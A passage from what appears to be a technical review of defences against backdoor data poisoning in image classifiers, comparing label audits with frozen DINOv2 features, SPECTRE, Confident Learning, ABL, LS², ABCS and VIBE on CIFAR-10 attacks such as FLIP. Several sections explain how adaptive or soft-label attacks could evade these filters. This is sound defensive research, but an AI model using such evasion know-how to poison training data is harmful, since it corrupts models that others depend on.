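$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here h̃ is a whitened feature vector and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, including the poison. When α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h̃. As α grows, the score approaches the squared component of h̃ along the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the example gives the poisoned direction e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times the weight of the other.

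An attack using 250 CIFAR-10 images with a one-pixel trigger succeeded 88.0% of the time after the spectral signatures defense and 0.1% of the time after SPECTRE. To find the target class, Hayase and colleagues run SPECTRE on every class and pick the one with the highest average score. This identified the correct class for all their attacks with a success rate above 33%.

The method has been less dependable in other tests. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, SPECTRE probably searched the wrong class under the adaptive attacks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) restricted SPECTRE to the target class and still got mixed results. It separated the poison in a test on house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image set.

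### Comparing a label with its image

SPECTRE uses labels only to sort images into classes. Other methods check whether a label fits the image it belongs to.

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes finding the k images whose features are closest to those of a given image, and deleting that image if its label is not the most common one among them. Peri and colleagues advise choosing k larger than twice the number of poisoned images, so that poisoned images cannot make up a majority of the neighbors. But *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) found that most poisoned images passed this check when they outnumbered the clean images of the class they were hidden among.

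Dey and Islam turn the vote into a score, the share of neighbours with a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\tilde y_j \ne \tilde y_i]$$

where N<sub>k</sub>(i) is the set of neighbours and ỹ is the label in the dataset. They use k = 20. If 14 of a truck's 20 neighbours say "truck" but its own label says "deer", its score is at least 0.7.

The prototype score compares an image with whole classes. The prototype μ<sub>c</sub> is the average feature vector of all images labeled c, scaled to length 1. With f<sub>i</sub> for the image's own features, also of length 1, the similarity s<sub>c</sub>(i) between the image and class c is the inner product of f<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>c</sub>. The score is the highest similarity to any class minus the similarity to the labeled class:

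$$p(i) = \max_c s_c(i) - s_{\tilde y_i}(i)$$

An image of a truck with a similarity of 0.8 to the truck prototype and 0.3 to the deer prototype scores 0 if labeled "truck" and 0.5 if labeled "deer". About 92% of the training images scored exactly 0.

The average for each class also includes the images falsely labelled as that class, which pull its prototype towards themselves. Dey and Islam therefore prefer a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class farthest from a provisional prototype and averages the rest again. They never varied the 20%, which happens to be close to the share of false labels in the target class (about 19% for truck to deer and 23% for dog to cat).

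Confident Learning comes from research on honest labelling mistakes. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, train a classifier by cross-validation, so that each image's predicted probabilities come from a model that did not train on that image. For each class j, they set a threshold equal to the average probability that the images labeled j get for j:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

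If an image labeled "deer" has a truck probability above the truck threshold, the method counts it as a probable truck. When an image passes the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the most probable of them. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labeling mistake depends on the true class but not on the particular image. FLIP violates this assumption because it picks individual images for their effect on training.

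### Changing only the feature space

For their comparison, Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels with FLIP and ran the same scores on features from these networks:

- The victim's ResNet-32, trained on the flipped labels.
- Two sizes of DINOv2, a public image encoder that its developers trained without labels. Dey and Islam left its weights frozen, so no CIFAR-10 label could affect the features.
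- A ResNet-32 trained on the true labels. A real defender could not have this network, but it shows whether any weakness of the victim's features comes from the architecture or from the false labels.

Two metrics measure detection. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen image with a correct label, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged images whose labels are flipped, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Guessing gives 0.03 here because 3% of the labels are flipped.

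For dog to cat, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 on the victim's features, 0.967 on the smaller DINOv2's and 0.995 on those of the clean ResNet-32. The AUPRC values, with truck to deer first and dog to cat second, show the same pattern:

| Score | Victim's features | DINOv2, small | DINOv2, large | Clean-label control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
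| Prototype | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

The control rules out the explanation that a small supervised network has poor features for this task, because the same architecture works almost perfectly if it never fits the false labels. To fit them, the victim's network has to move the dogs with flipped labels in among the cats, where most of their neighbours are also labelled "cat".

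This may also explain why Deep k-NN did so well in tests by its inventors, Peri and colleagues. In one experiment, it found 799 of 800 poisoned images and deleted only 0.6% of the clean ones, but the features came from a network trained only on clean data.

A defender could skip the encoder and look for images on which the victim's network has a high loss. This worked better than neighbour disagreement on the victim's features, but finding 90% of the flips meant deleting 14,382 clean images for truck to deer and 29,393 for dog to cat.

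Frozen features do not help every method. Within the "cat" class, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the victim's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method looks for the distinct group that a network creates when it learns a backdoor, and a frozen encoder has not learned the backdoor. An AUROC of 0.122 means that the ranking was mostly backwards, which contradicts Dey and Islam's conclusion that the clusters carry no information about the poison, since an uninformative score would give about 0.5. The clusters were nearly equal in size (47.7% and 52.3%), so the rule that treats the smaller one as suspicious probably picked the wrong one.

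### What each defence deletes

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network three times for each defence. SPECTRE used the victim's features, while the trimmed prototype score used features from the smaller DINOv2 model. The last two columns are averages in percent.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.47 | 99.73 |
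| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.23 | 0.20 |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.33 | 94.67 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12 | 51.30 |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.88 | 24.30 |

Both defences stopped the truck attack, but SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype audit deleted about 6% of the dataset. A network trained on the true labels had a clean accuracy of 92.57%, so the audit recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the attack. Neither defence completely removed the backdoor on dogs. A network trained on the true labels also mistook 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so not all of the remaining 24.3% is due to the attack.

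The methods differ more in how many clean images they delete. To find at least 90% of the truck-to-deer label flips, the prototype audit deleted 69 correctly labeled images, while SPECTRE deleted 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. SPECTRE found only 84.9% of the dog-to-cat flips, even after deleting half of every class.

The figure of 20% per class depends on how the defender uses SPECTRE. Dey and Islam assume that no defender knows the target class, but the original method includes a step for identifying it. If that step works against FLIP, SPECTRE would delete 1.5 times the 1,500 flips, or 2,250 images, all from one class. Dey and Islam acknowledge that SPECTRE is roughly competitive on dog to cat when it is given the class. It then found 82.8% of the flips and lost 1,739 clean images, while the prototype audit found 90% and lost 2,082. On truck to deer,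 the audit would probably keep its advantage, since it lost only 69 clean images.

The audit's deletion budgets, 2,981 and 2,728 images, also come from counting the images whose neighbour disagreement exceeded 0.5, meaning that most neighbours had another label. The same threshold on the untrimmed prototype score would have flagged 61 images for truck to deer and 3 for dog to cat, so a defender who uses prototypes needs another rule to decide how many images to delete.

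The audit took less computing time than SPECTRE. It took 3,650 seconds in total, with 278 for running the small encoder over the dataset and 3,372 for training the network. SPECTRE took 6,746 seconds because it needs two training runs, one to get the features and one after the deletion.

### A better detection score can leave a worse model

The next table compares five scores on the smaller DINOv2's features, with the same number of deletions for each. The similarity version of the neighbour score uses how close the neighbours are rather than only counting them.

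| Score | Truck to deer: AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success (%) | Dog to cat: AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.986 | 0.614 | 8.6 | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6 |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.987 | 0.630 | 11.4 | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9 |
| Prototype | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.4 | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0 |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.2 | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7 |
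| Confident Learning | not reported | 0.584 | 51.3 | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3 |

On dog to cat, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype score but left attack success 2.6 times as high. AUROC covers the whole ranking of 50,000 images, while the defender deletes only about the top 5%. A score could rank 2,728 clean images first, then all 1,500 flips, then everything else. Each flip would outrank 94.4% of the clean images, giving an AUROC of 0.944, but deleting the top 2,728 images would remove no flips.

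AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking and predicts the outcome better, though not reliably. On truck to deer, neighbour disagreement and Confident Learning had similar AUPRC values, 0.614 and 0.584, but left attack success rates of 8.6% and 51.3%. This is probably because attack success rises steeply with the number of flips, from 12.4% at 150 to 54.9% at 300 in Jha and colleagues' experiments. Neighbour disagreement found 91.3% of the flips and missed about 130, which is consistent with its 8.6% attack success rate. If Confident Learning found 80% and missed about 300, that alone could explain the gap.

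Confident Learning may also be handicapped here because it uses the labels to train its classifier, even though the DINOv2 features were learned without them. Cross-validation keeps an image's own label out of its prediction, but the classifier still trains on the false labels of similar images.

Dey and Islam also cite smaller reversals, which are weaker evidence. For example, the plain prototype score's result was 23.0% and the trimmed score's was 25.7%, even though the trimmed score had the better AUPRC. The trimmed score's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across training runs, so the 2.7-point gap could easily be chance.

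### Counting the flips that would look normal

The prototype audit eliminated the truck attack but only reduced the dog attack. Dey and Islam looked for a way to predict such differences from the encoder. For a pair of classes, they compute the neighbour disagreement of every source-class image as if it were labelled with the target class. They then count the images that score 0.5 or less, which an attacker could relabel without most of the neighbours disagreeing.

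| Attack | Possible stealthy flips | AUPRC of the trimmed prototype score | Attack success without a defence (%) | After the audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4 | 24.6 |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4 | 24.4 |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7 | 24.3 |

Detection got worse as the count of possible flips rose, but the final success rate was the same for 72 flips as for 265. At most, the count distinguishes pairs with no stealthy flips from pairs with some. Even this rests on one example, since Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, out of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs.

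The audit can miss flips even when the count is zero. In the truck attack, neighbour disagreement missed about 130 of the 1,500 flips. Some flips involve other classes, which the count ignores, and flipped images that lie close together make one another's labels look normal. On dog to cat, the same score missed about 485 flips, well above the 265 the count allows. A defender also cannot compute the count on a suspect dataset, because doing so requires the true labels.

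### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the encoder, the score and the code. This attacker considers only images whose score stays below a limit after relabeling, and chooses the ones that FLIP rates most useful.

The results reversed the earlier ranking. When an attacker targeted the prototype score on dog to cat, that score found only 1.4% of the flips, while neighbour disagreement found 58.5% of them. Neighbour disagreement is also harder to target. At the same limit, the attacker could place 579 flips against the prototype score but only 5 against neighbour disagreement. Dey and Islam attribute this to its coarseness. With 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values, so an attacker cannot lower it in small steps.

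However, finding more flips made little difference to attack success after retraining. In a test where the defender deleted 5% of the data, the prototype score found 28.4% of the flips placed against it, and neighbour disagreement found 45.0%. After retraining, the attack success rates were 24.2% and 22.2% respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three training runs. Deleting images lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points.

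Dey and Islam describe this as saturation but do not establish its cause. One possible cause is that the audit also deletes useful images. If a dog with a flipped label sits among cats, the correctly labeled dogs near it also have mostly cats as neighbours, so the audit deletes them too. Those images would have taught the network to tell such dogs from cats.

Another possible explanation is that the backdoor was already weak before the defence was applied. The figures imply that the adapted attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP. As with the plain relabeling of trucks, some of the adapted attack's success may be ordinary confusion between the two classes. Testing the same dog images without the trigger would show how much.

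The attack therefore lost most of its strength when this attacker evaded the audit. A stronger attacker could train FLIP's labels with the limit built in, instead of picking from labels that FLIP had already optimised. Dey and Islam did not test such an attack and do not claim robustness to it.

### How far the results replicate and extend

The replication matches the published results closely, with one exception. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

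| Truck to deer, ResNet-32 | Published | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 92.38 / 0.1 | 92.57 / 0.1 |
| Sinusoidal trigger, 1,500 flips | 89.87 / 99.8 | 89.47 / 99.73 |
| The same, after SPECTRE | 91.47 / 1.7 | 90.94 / 0.97 |
| Patch trigger, 1,500 flips | 89.91 / 99.9 | 89.94 / 32.4 |

Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner of the image instead of all four, changing a quarter as many pixels, so their patch result is not a fair test of the original claim. They ran this test only once and draw no conclusions about defences from it.

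All the audit results come from one trigger, one dataset, one victim architecture, one number of flips and four pairs of classes. Three of the pairs are among the four with the most room for stealthy flips, so the audit may do better on a typical pair. Dey and Islam have released their code and three of the four label sets, but not the dog-to-cat set, which produced several of the most striking results.

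The choice of encoder matters at least as much. DINOv2 classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing them with their nearest neighbours, while the ResNet-32 reaches 92.57% on true labels, so the defender in this experiment already had a better classifier than the one they were trying to protect. The audit could lose much of its power on medical scans or satellite images, where a public encoder may not group images by class. Dey and Islam call this their main limitation.

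### Sampled and vector labels

Dey and Islam tested only rounded labels on untouched images, so what follows is inference from their formulas.

A defender could apply the audit unchanged to the attacks of Peng and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues, which use hard labels and visible triggers. Roughly half of the triggered images in those attacks have false labels. If the trigger is small, a frozen encoder should still place a triggered dog near other dogs, so the label "cat" would stand out. The audit would miss the triggered images with true labels, but these weaken the backdoor once the falsely labeled ones are removed. Spreading labels over several classes would then protect the attack much less than it does against filters that look for a separate group. A trigger that covers the whole image might move the features enough to make the audit fail.

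Vector labels such as softFLIP's require new scores. Neighbour disagreement could become the average distance between the label vectors q, and the prototype score could weight the similarities by the label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\sum_c |q_{j,c}-q_{i,c}|$$

$$p(i) = \max_c s_c(i) - \sum_c q_{i,c}\,s_c(i)$$

Both reduce to the original formulas when the labels are hard. Each class prototype would also have to become a weighted average, with each image weighted by its label's entry for that class.

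Soft labels would make the signal from each image much weaker. The truck from the earlier example scores 0.5 with the hard label "deer" but only 0.1 with a label of 0.8 "truck" and 0.2 "deer". A benign teacher's labels also score above zero whenever they give some probability to a second class, so the defender needs to know how much spread is normal. A second teacher from an unrelated source could show this, as could human judgements. CIFAR-10H provides soft labels collected from people for this image set, but most datasets have no equivalent. Confident Learning is a doubtful substitute, because *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors Confident Learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

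Since softFLIP can change every label slightly, the defender would also have to look for patterns across many images. Suppose honest labels differ from the reference by about 0.1 at random. A shift of 0.02 is undetectable in one label, but an average shift of 0.02 over 5,000 truck images is 14 standard errors from zero. An attacker can keep the average shift at zero by raising the deer probability for some trucks and lowering it for others, as FLIP's method allows. The test would therefore have to check whether the differences from the reference vary systematically with the images' features.

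Deletion would not make sense if every label were suspect. The defender could instead replace the labels with the reference or mix the two, then retrain to judge the result. Mixing may not be enough, since softFLIP's patch attack survived it.

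## Training methods that separate or neutralise poisoned samples

The label audit depends on a public encoder that suits the images. A defender without one can instead change how the network trains on the suspect data, either to make the poison easier to filter out or to keep the backdoor from forming. Several of these methods classify a sample by how quickly the network learns it, and soft labels interfere with that signal.

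### Anti-Backdoor Learning: isolating what the network learns first

Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) in 2021, which uses the training loss to identify poisoned samples. They observed that the loss on poisoned samples drops abruptly in the first epochs, before the loss on clean samples does. A plausible reason is that the trigger looks much the same in every image and always comes with the same label, whereas the features of an ordinary class, such as cats, vary between images. ABL trains for a few epochs, isolates the samples with the lowest loss and continues training. It then raises the loss on the isolated samples by gradient ascent, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trace a series of later defences to the same observation.

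ABL lowers accuracy when the training data is clean. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 37.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. With a typical isolation rate of 1%, ABL unlearns 500 of CIFAR-10's training images even if they are all clean, which probably explains part of the drop.

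### What a soft label does to loss, entropy and margin

The table shows the outputs calculated for a ten-class network that matches its training labels on average without memorising individual ones. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest other logit. Entropy is in nats, so ten equal probabilities give 2.30.

| Training image | Loss | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 99% confidence | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.8 |
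| Triggered, hard target label, 99.9% confidence | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| Triggered, vector label with 0.6 for the target | 1.55 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| Triggered, sampled from that vector, drew the target | 0.51 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| Triggered, sampled from that vector, drew another class | 3.11 | 1.55 | −2.6 |
| Triggered, half labelled as the target and half as the true class | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Only the hard-labelled trigger has a lower loss than a clean image. The loss on the other triggers has a floor, and the loss on clean images soon drops below it. An untrained network starts with a loss near 2.30 on every image, and with a vector label of 0.6 the loss can fall only to 1.55. ABL would therefore isolate and unlearn easy clean images and leave the backdoor in place. If the network memorised the sampled labels one by one, their loss would eventually fall too, but probably late, as it does for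 difficult clean images.

### LS²: smoothing each label by how fast the network learns it

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LS2*, use label smoothing to restore the gap in latent features that filters need. (This is a different Peng from the one behind the label-smoothed attack of 2022.) Their method, LS², stands for learning speed-driven label smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Train for 10 epochs with a smoothing parameter of 0.1 for every label, and record each sample's margin at every epoch.
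2. Average the margins of each sample. The result, called the area under the margin (AUM), is high for samples that the network learns quickly.
3. Convert the averages into individual smoothing parameters between 0 and β = 0.2, with the most smoothing for the samples learned fastest.
4. Train for the remaining 90 epochs with the new labels, and pass the latent features to a filter such as SPECTRE.

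The conversion in step 3 is linear:

$$\alpha_i = \beta\,\frac{\text{AUM}_i-\text{AUM}_{\min}}{\text{AUM}_{\max}-\text{AUM}_{\min}}$$

Suppose the averages run from −1 to 1, and a clean cat image has an average of 0.6 while a triggered dog image labelled "cat" has −0.5. Their smoothing parameters are then 0.16 and 0.05. With ten classes, the smoothed labels give target logit gaps of 3.98 and 5.25, so training pulls the two images towards different distances from the decision boundary even though both are labelled "cat".

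The attacker and the defender both rely on the fact that a soft label determines the logit gap. An attacker softens the labels of triggered images to weaken the network's response to the trigger. LS² softens every label, but by different amounts, and a filter can use the resulting difference in either direction. Smoothing also makes the network less confident, but this doesn't matter because the defender uses this network only for its features, then deletes the flagged samples and trains another.

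Peng, Yang and colleagues show that label smoothing adds a penalty to the loss that pushes all features of a class in the same direction, with a strength proportional to α. Smoothing all samples equally therefore moves poisoned and clean ones alike and shouldn't separate them. In their experiments it often did, probably because smoothing also tightens the clusters, leaving less natural variation to hide the difference between poisoned and clean samples.

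The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. Both adaptive attacks used 150 payload and 150 regularisation samples. Each cell gives the percentage of payload samples that the filter removed, then the attack success rate after retraining.

| Attack and filter | Ordinary labels | Equal smoothing | LS² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend, spectral signatures | 0.7 / 71.8 | 33.3 / 52.5 | 72.7 / 2.7 |
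| Adaptive-Blend, SCAn | 11.3 / 70.2 | 13.3 / 69.6 | 72.7 / 5.1 |
| Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE | 2.6 / 71.2 | 66.7 / 13.7 | 82.0 / 2.4 |
| Adaptive-Patch, spectral signatures | 5.3 / 77.4 | 40.0 / 44.6 | 63.3 / 5.1 |
| Adaptive-Patch, SCAn | 6.0 / 74.6 | 32.0 / 72.3 | 54.7 / 13.5 |
| Adaptive-Patch, SPECTRE | 4.0 / 77.2 | 78.0 / 4.3 | 80.0 / 2.5 |

Activation clustering hardly improved with either kind of smoothing. SPECTRE with LS² brought attack success below 8.2% in every test across eight attacks, four image sets and two networks. Equal smoothing was less dependable. When used with SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, it raised the final attack success rate from 5.1% to 40.2% for a low-frequency trigger and from 0.5% to 73.3% for a sinusoidal one.

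The experiments help the filters by giving spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisoned samples, which a defender would have to guess. The starting detection rate is also unusually low, since SPECTRE found 90.2% of Adaptive-Blend's payload on a ResNet-18 in Qi and colleagues' companion paper. The wider search there doesn't explain the difference, because a removal rate of 2.6% here means SPECTRE searched the right class but ranked the payload no better than chance.

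Peng, Yang and colleagues also attacked their own method. Their Adap-SIG attack puts parts of a sinusoidal pattern on images of the target class and keeps the labels, so that the poisoned images are about as easy to learn as clean ones. With 150 poisoned images and half of the pattern on each, the attack succeeded 41.7% of the time without a defence and 12.5% after SPECTRE with LS². At 1% poisoning, it succeeded 83.7% of the time without a defence and 4.7% with the defence. All the labels in this attack are correct and hard, so it tests the assumption about learning speed but not how the defence handles soft labels.

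With vector labels, the smoothing might hurt the defence. A label of 0.6 leaves a triggered image with a gap of about 2.6. Clean images at 99.9% confidence have a gap of 9.1, which LS² would reduce to about 4, much closer to that of the triggered image. Tighter clusters could compensate, so an experiment is needed to tell which effect is larger.

### Poison can be fast or slow to learn

ABL relies on networks learning poisoned samples quickly, but Peng, Yang and colleagues found the opposite for most attacks. After ten epochs, poisoned samples from all six attacks with false labels had lower average margins than clean samples. Clean-label poison had similar or higher margins. LS² can work with either pattern, provided the poisoned and clean samples differ.

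They explain the conflict by the choice of measure. The loss depends on the probability of the labelled class, whereas the margin also takes the runner-up into account, and a triggered dog may still look like a dog to the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two measures are linked:

$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; \ln\!\left(1+e^{-\text{margin}}\right)$$

A sample with a negative margin has a loss of at least 0.69, so it can't have a very low loss at the same epoch.

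The poisoning rate is a more likely cause. At 10%, a batch of 128 contains about 13 poisoned images. At 0.3%, the rate for six of the eight attacks in the LS² tests on CIFAR-10, only about one poisoned image appears in every two or three batches. ABL's results against the ordinary Blend attack on CIFAR-10 fit this. The attack's success rate after ABL was 1.6% at 10% poisoning in the VIBE experiments described below, 35.0% at 5% in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, and 47.5% at 0.3% in Peng, Yang and colleagues'. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the opacity of the trigger, but an attacker may still be able to keep poisoned images from looking "fast" by poisoning fewer of them.

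### ABCS: training on the uncertain half

Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), a 2026 method by Zhao and Wressnegger, selects a coreset, a small subset of the data that is informative enough to train on, instead of trying to find all the poison. It chooses samples on which the network's predictions are uncertain, because these are informative. Predictions on hard-labelled poison soon stop being uncertain, so this selection tends to leave it out.

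A single measurement is unreliable, because the difference in entropy shrinks towards the end of training and varies between runs. ABCS therefore averages over T epochs:

$$\text{CENT}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t(x)-H_t^{\min}}{H_t^{\max}-H_t^{\min}}$$

Here H is the entropy of the prediction, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all training samples in that epoch. The procedure has three phases:

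1. Train for 10 epochs to set the size of the coreset, using the average entropy of correctly classified samples as the threshold.
2. For 40 epochs, train on everything, then "unlearn" the samples with above-average entropy by training them on heavily smoothed labels. Measure the entropy of every sample again and update its average.
3. Keep the samples with the highest averages and train a new network on them with ordinary labels.

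The second phase smooths the labels of mostly clean samples. With ten classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.9, the labelled class gets 0.19 and every other class 0.09, so the network learns to predict almost equal probabilities for these samples. An extra penalty keeps the weights close to their previous values. Samples that the network classifies confidently, including the hard-labelled poison, are not smoothed, so the difference in entropy between the two groups grows. This step mattered most for WaNet, the warping trigger, which the network learns more slowly.

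On CIFAR-10, where most attacks poisoned 5% of the images, ABCS kept 54% to 58% of the images and reduced the average success rate of eight attacks to 1.8%. Average accuracy was 94.4% with and without the defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points. The whole procedure took 0.75 to 1.25 times as long as ordinary training because the final run uses a smaller dataset.

Adaptive-Blend was the hardest of the eight attacks. It still succeeded 5.7% of the time, and 0.54% of the coreset, about 150 images, was poisoned. Qi and colleagues' original attack succeeded 76.5% of the time with only 150 payload samples. The success rate may be lower here because ABCS also kept regularisation samples, which weaken the backdoor and which the network would also find uncertain.

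A soft-labelled attack could make ABCS likely to keep triggered images and discard clean ones. At its optimum, the vector label of 0.6 gives an entropy of 1.55 nats, two-thirds of the maximum, while easy clean images are close to zero. If all 500 triggered images in a dataset of 50,000 ended up in a coreset of 27,500, the poisoning rate would rise from 1% to 1.8%. This is an inference from the formula, but Zhao and Wressnegger did test four adaptive attacks built to raise the uncertainty or learning difficulty of poisoned samples. Those tests are more relevant to a defender worried about soft labels than the main comparison.

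Other recent methods also use entropy. Yan and You (2026), in *Backdoor Poisoned Sample Detection via Reverse Forgetting*, make a poisoned network forget the clean majority while reinforcing the suspicious samples, and then classify samples by entropy. They report finding 99.28% of the poison from four classic attacks, with 0.06% false positives. These results don't show whether the method works when the label itself keeps the entropy high. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP, a public model trained on images and text. Because CLIP never trained on the poisoned samples' soft labels, those labels can't set a minimum for the entropy of its predictions.

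### VIBE: treating every label as possibly wrong

Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, avoid sorting samples by learning speed. Their method, VIBE, treats the given label y as evidence about an unknown clean label l. It models the probability of the given label as

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{l} p(y\mid l,x)\;p(l\mid x)$$

The last factor is the classifier that the defender wants. The other one describes how clean labels turn into the given ones, including any changes by an attacker. Training alternates between two steps, a scheme known as expectation-maximisation:

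- The E-step computes a pseudolabel for each image, a probability vector over the possible clean classes.
- The M-step updates the network by gradient descent so that the classifier predicts the pseudolabels and the other factor explains the given labels.

Suppose the classifier gives a triggered dog labelled "cat" a probability of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat", and that under the model of the labels, 5% of dogs and 97% of cats carry the label "cat". Multiplying the probabilities for each class gives 0.0495 for "dog" and 0.0097 for "cat", so the pseudolabel is 84% dog. If the classifier were only 80% sure of "dog", the pseudolabel would be 17% dog. VIBE therefore corrects a false label only when the classifier strongly favours another class.

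The actual E-step also controls the size of each class. It solves an optimal transport problem, which asks how to distribute fixed amounts from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{Q}\;\sum_{i,l} Q_{il}\,M_{il}-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(Q),\qquad M_{il}=-\ln\big[p(y_i\mid l,x_i)\,p(l\mid x_i)\big]$$

Each of the N images has a mass of 1/N to distribute over the classes, and each class must receive its estimated share of the total. Assigning an image to an implausible class incurs a larger penalty. The entropy term H(Q) keeps the assignments soft and makes the problem fast to solve.

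The scheme can converge to a bad solution if the classifier initially relies on the trigger. Sabolić and colleagues therefore first train the feature extractor on the poisoned images without labels. This step makes VIBE similar to the frozen-feature audit, but VIBE later trains the extractor on the pseudolabels.

VIBE sometimes removes data in a preprocessing step. Clean-label attacks distort images enough to separate them from the rest in the self-supervised features, so this step groups the images by their nearest neighbours and deletes the most distant group if it lies beyond a set threshold. This lowered the success rate of the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 from 14% to 6.3%.

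With the full method, the average attack success rate across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 3.2%, and accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 94.5% for undefended networks. A simpler variant assumes that the given label depends only on the clean label, not on the image. Its average attack success rate was 6.8%, largely because Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% against the full method.

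The reason may be that flips are rare. If 1% of the images are payload samples spread evenly over the classes, only about 1% of dogs carry the target label. Using 1% instead of 5% in the example above lowers the pseudolabel from 84% to 51% dog, because a flip is then less likely. The full version can learn that flips occur with the trigger. However, the simpler variant did better against Adaptive-Patch, at 1.1% versus 8.6%, so this can't be a general rule.

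Sabolić and colleagues attribute VIBE's robustness at different poisoning rates to its pseudolabels, which matched 99% of the clean labels on CIFAR-10. At 10% poisoning, that match is good evidence that the pseudolabels correct poisoned labels, but at 1% the given labels would match just as well without any correction.

VIBE's central assumption doesn't involve low loss or low entropy, so soft labels don't directly undermine it. Sampled labels already fit the model, although flips could be harder to correct when there are fewer of them for each pair of classes. Vector labels would need a different formula, such as one that averages ln p(y | l, x) over the label's entries. The defence would still depend on whether the features place a triggered dog among other dogs. Sabolić and colleagues tried to prevent this with a trigger designed to move self-supervised features towards the target class,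 but the attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

The VIBE paper describes the method's computational requirements as similar to those of earlier methods, but the comparison depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, VIBE took 9.4 hours, including 8.5 for pre-training, while two competing defences, ASD and Victim and Beneficiary, took 3.8 and 2.7 hours. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, VIBE took 9.3 hours including pre-training, compared with 7.2 for ASD and 51.5 for Victim and Beneficiary.

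### Which attacks the experiments cover

The accuracy column compares each defence with undefended training on CIFAR-10, attack by attack. The row for VIBE refers to its full version.

| Method | Attacks in the main tests | Labels spread over classes | Adaptive attack on the method | Change in accuracy (points) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS² with SPECTRE | BadNet, Blend, ISSBA, low-frequency, label-consistent, SIG, Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | Both adaptive attacks | Partial sinusoidal trigger with correct labels | −5.2 to −0.4 | Two training runs plus the filter, no times given |
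| ABCS | BadNet, Blend, label-consistent, IAB, WaNet, ISSBA, low-frequency, Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Four, aimed at uncertainty or learning difficulty | −0.6 to +0.4 | 0.75 to 1.25 times ordinary training |
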